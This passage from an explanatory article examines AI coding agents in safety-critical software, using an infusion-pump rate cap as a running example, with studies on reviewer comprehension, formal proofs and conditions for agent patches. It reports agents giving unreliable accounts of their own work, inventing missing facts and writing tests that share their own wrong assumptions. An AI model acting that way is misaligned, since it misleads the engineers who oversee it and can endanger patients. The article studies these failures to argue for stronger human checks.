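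The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

In *AI-Based Tooling*, presented at the same workshop, Charrier (2026) explains why existing qualification rules suit language models badly. The rules were written for predictable tools, but a model's answers are approximations, and it may be impossible to explain them or estimate how often they are wrong. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the rules change. EASA's conference paper warns that having a human in the loop is not enough on its own, and that the person's role must be clear and workable.

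### Whether reviewers understand the code

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people understand code less well when AI wrote it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) analysed results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of Java alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. An experimenter then planted small errors in all three, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and the participants looked for them.

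| Code | Planted errors found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot cut programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but people did not use the saved time for more testing. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. Participants who relied most on the generated code also took longer to find each error.

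In the second experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game as a website. Half had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory.

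The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, so if the scores were normally distributed, the average agent user did worse than almost 80% of the chatbot group. When the students had to extend their websites without the agent, the agent group did not do much better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

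Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. These subgroups had only seven and six people, and the students who approved changes file by file already knew more about web programming.

Neither experiment involved professionals reviewing safety-critical code, and both used models that are now old. The evidence is also mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

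An independent reviewer has never written the code under review, so the third row of the table describes their position whether a colleague or an agent wrote it. With an agent, the project loses the author, who would otherwise be a second person who knows the code. Suppose that an author and a reviewer each look for errors and miss them independently, at the rates in the table:

| Who checks the code | Errors that everyone misses |
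|---|---|
| Author who wrote it alone, and a reviewer | 0.115 × 0.331 = 3.8% |
| Author who used a chatbot, and a reviewer | 0.200 × 0.331 = 6.6% |
| Two reviewers, with an agent as the author | 0.331 × 0.331 = 11.0% |
| One reviewer, with an agent as the author | 33.1% |

The real figures would differ, since people tend to miss the same errors. The calculation also overstates how well human authors catch their own errors, because the experimenter planted the errors in code that had been correct, and participants found many of them by remembering what they had written. Memory wouldn't help an author who misunderstood the code from the start, for instance by assuming the pump's limit was in mL/h.

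But an author has to open files and make decisions, and may discover the unit while doing so, whereas a reviewer who sees only `min(rate, limit)` has less reason to look for it.

### What a formal proof guarantees

In a formal proof, engineers state in mathematical terms what the code must do, and a program checks every step of an argument that it does so for all inputs. It doesn't matter who wrote the code or the proof, because the checker accepts only valid steps. Here is a specification that the agent's `cap_rate` function has to satisfy:

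```
for every rate and limit:  cap_rate(rate, limit) <= limit
```

The function satisfies the specification, but the pump still overdoses the patient. At 250 mL/h, the function returns 250, which is less than 1,667. A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy the specification if the limit was never negative, so the specification must also require the pump to deliver the nurse's rate when that rate is within the limit.

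A better specification describes the motor:

```
motor speed in µL/min <= ceiling in mL/h × 1000 / 60
```

With a ceiling of 100, the checker would reject the agent's patch, because a rate of 250 mL/h runs the motor at 4,167 µL/min. It would also reject the correct patch, because the stored limit of 1,667 is slightly higher than the right-hand side, 1,666.67. Attempting the proof would therefore reveal that someone has to decide how much rounding to allow.

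But if the person writing the specification misreads the 1,667 in the configuration file as mL/h, the permitted speed becomes 27,783 µL/min. The faulty patch never exceeds that, so the checker proves that the code meets the specification, even though both are wrong. A proof also depends on the assumption that the compiler, motor and sensors behave as the specification's writer expected.

So the specification is the part that most needs a person who knows the pump, and some researchers are using models to help with it. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a workflow, illustrated with automatic emergency braking, in which a model turns the requirements into a single structured description. Other models then use that description to produce both the code and a formal model for early checks. This saves work, but an error in the description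 would appear in both the code and the formal model, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Results so far are modest. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the automatic checker of the same name, reports that the University of Manchester and Lockheed Martin combined the checker with a language model. On nine of Lockheed's specifications, the combination reached 46.5% accuracy, about the same as a NASA tool, with fewer false alarms.

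*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) keeps the formal requirements separate from model-generated code. The researchers checked code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o with the same tools they use on engineers' code. In several cases the models followed the intended interface even though the prompt omitted its formal contract, but the verifier still needed the contract to confirm this. These were preliminary trials on two modules, and neither they nor the Lockheed work shows whether agents can keep proofs up to date as a large system changes.

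### Restricting the agent's job

A team can also limit the damage by choosing what the agent may do.

**Writing tests** is a good candidate because people can check each test separately. For example, one rule stops the pump's motor if it is running and there is either air in the line or an open door. An agent could propose the four tests that MC/DC requires for these three conditions, and an engineer would compare their expected outcomes with the requirement. Wrong tests that fail on correct code are easy to notice, but someone still has to check every expected result because a wrong test can also pass on faulty code.

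**Analysing code** is also fairly safe if a person confirms each finding. But one of Charrier's examples of useful AI, writing requirements from existing code, is riskier than it looks. An agent that did this for the faulty cap might write that the pump limits the rate to 1,667 mL/h. Tests based on that requirement would pass despite the fault, and the record would be complete and consistent.

Small local changes are harder to define. The pump patch that caused an overdose added one comparison, so a limit on the number of lines would not have stopped it. A better rule would exclude changes that alter any value, unit, timing or data that another part of the program uses. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would count as small and local, but capping the pump's rate would not. An engineer who knows the system should apply the rule, because it depends on what the other parts use.

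Design changes usually span many files, and agents have done worst on multi-file changes. In a safety-critical system, a design change can also invalidate earlier evidence about parts that nobody edited.

### Arguments for and against wider use

People miss many errors too. In the experiment with planted errors, they missed a third of those in unfamiliar code that was only one method long. *The End of Code Review* argues that human review adds little, citing a Microsoft study which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep logical errors. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history for every change, at any hour. There is some evidence that agents can review code well, since they found faults in most of the migrated programs that had passed every fixed test.

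Cost is another argument for using agents on tests and analysis. According to *ESBMC*, engineers working on level A flight software produce 3 to 12 lines a day, at about $100 per line. At that pace, writing the code can only be a small part of the work. If coding takes a tenth of the time, an agent that wrote code instantly would save at most a tenth. Cheaper tests and analysis could save far more, or let companies run checks they now skip.

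At AUMOVIO, nine developers tried an assistant with three separate tools for generating, editing and checking code. In a survey after two weeks, they voted the checking tool the most used, but only by four votes to three. Developers also ran it on code that people had written. Only one developer said the assistant's output always followed the rules.

One argument against using coding agents on safety-critical software is that different models often lack the same facts and can make the same mistakes, so another agent's approval is weaker evidence than an independent engineer's. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn about this when the code generator and the checker come from the same family of models. Agents also give unreliable accounts of their own work. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents were asked to build other agents, documents this misreporting and treats it as a safety problem. Agents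 can also produce patches faster than people can understand them.

Nobody seems to have compared the rate of dangerous mistakes by agents and qualified engineers working under the same safety process. Until someone does, the comparison with human error can justify adding a check but not removing one. An agent that looks for faults after people have done all the required checks can find something they missed. If it finds nothing, the product is no worse, as long as the reviewers don't become less careful because the agent is there. Even *The End of Code Review* would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code that a named person must answer for.

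### Conditions for letting an agent change the code

If a manufacturer wants an agent to write patches as well, the failures in earlier experiments suggest what it should require:

| Condition | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| An engineer who knows the system lists the parts that the change could affect. The agent may add to the list but not shorten it. | Agents miss relevant files, or stop after changing some of them. |
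| People write the requirement and the expected test results, with units, and the agent cannot edit them. | Agents write tests that share their own wrong assumptions. |
| The agent names the file and line behind each fact it relies on, and has an easy way to stop and report a gap. | Agents invent facts they lack and carry on. |
| Software that the agent cannot change runs all the tests, on real or simulated hardware, and produces the record. | Agents misreport their work, and code that compiles can still fail in the device. |
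| Before anything runs, a reviewer predicts what the changed product will do with particular inputs. | People approve code that they don't understand. |
| The team limits how many patches each reviewer handles. | Agents produce patches faster than people can review them. |
| The team assesses the agent again when its model or harness changes. | Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. |

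The third condition would probably have exposed the pump error first. The agent would have had to cite a line showing that the limit is in mL/h, and no such line exists. If it had cited the 1,667 in the configuration file, a reviewer could have seen that the number had no unit. A reviewer who predicted that an entry of 250 mL/h would run the motor at 1,667 µL/min would then have seen it run at 4,167 µL/min in the simulator.

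The conditions would work less well when nobody in the process has the relevant knowledge. If a doctor may exceed the ceiling in an emergency, but neither the requirement nor the reviewer mentions it, a patch could pass every check and still prevent an urgent treatment. The manufacturer would have to ask the people who use the pump about such exceptions.

Reviewers also have to stay able to make good predictions, so engineers should keep making some changes by hand. Together, these conditions would use up much of the time the agent saves. For software like the pump's, the savings are likely to come more from faster searching, testing and analysis than from writing code.
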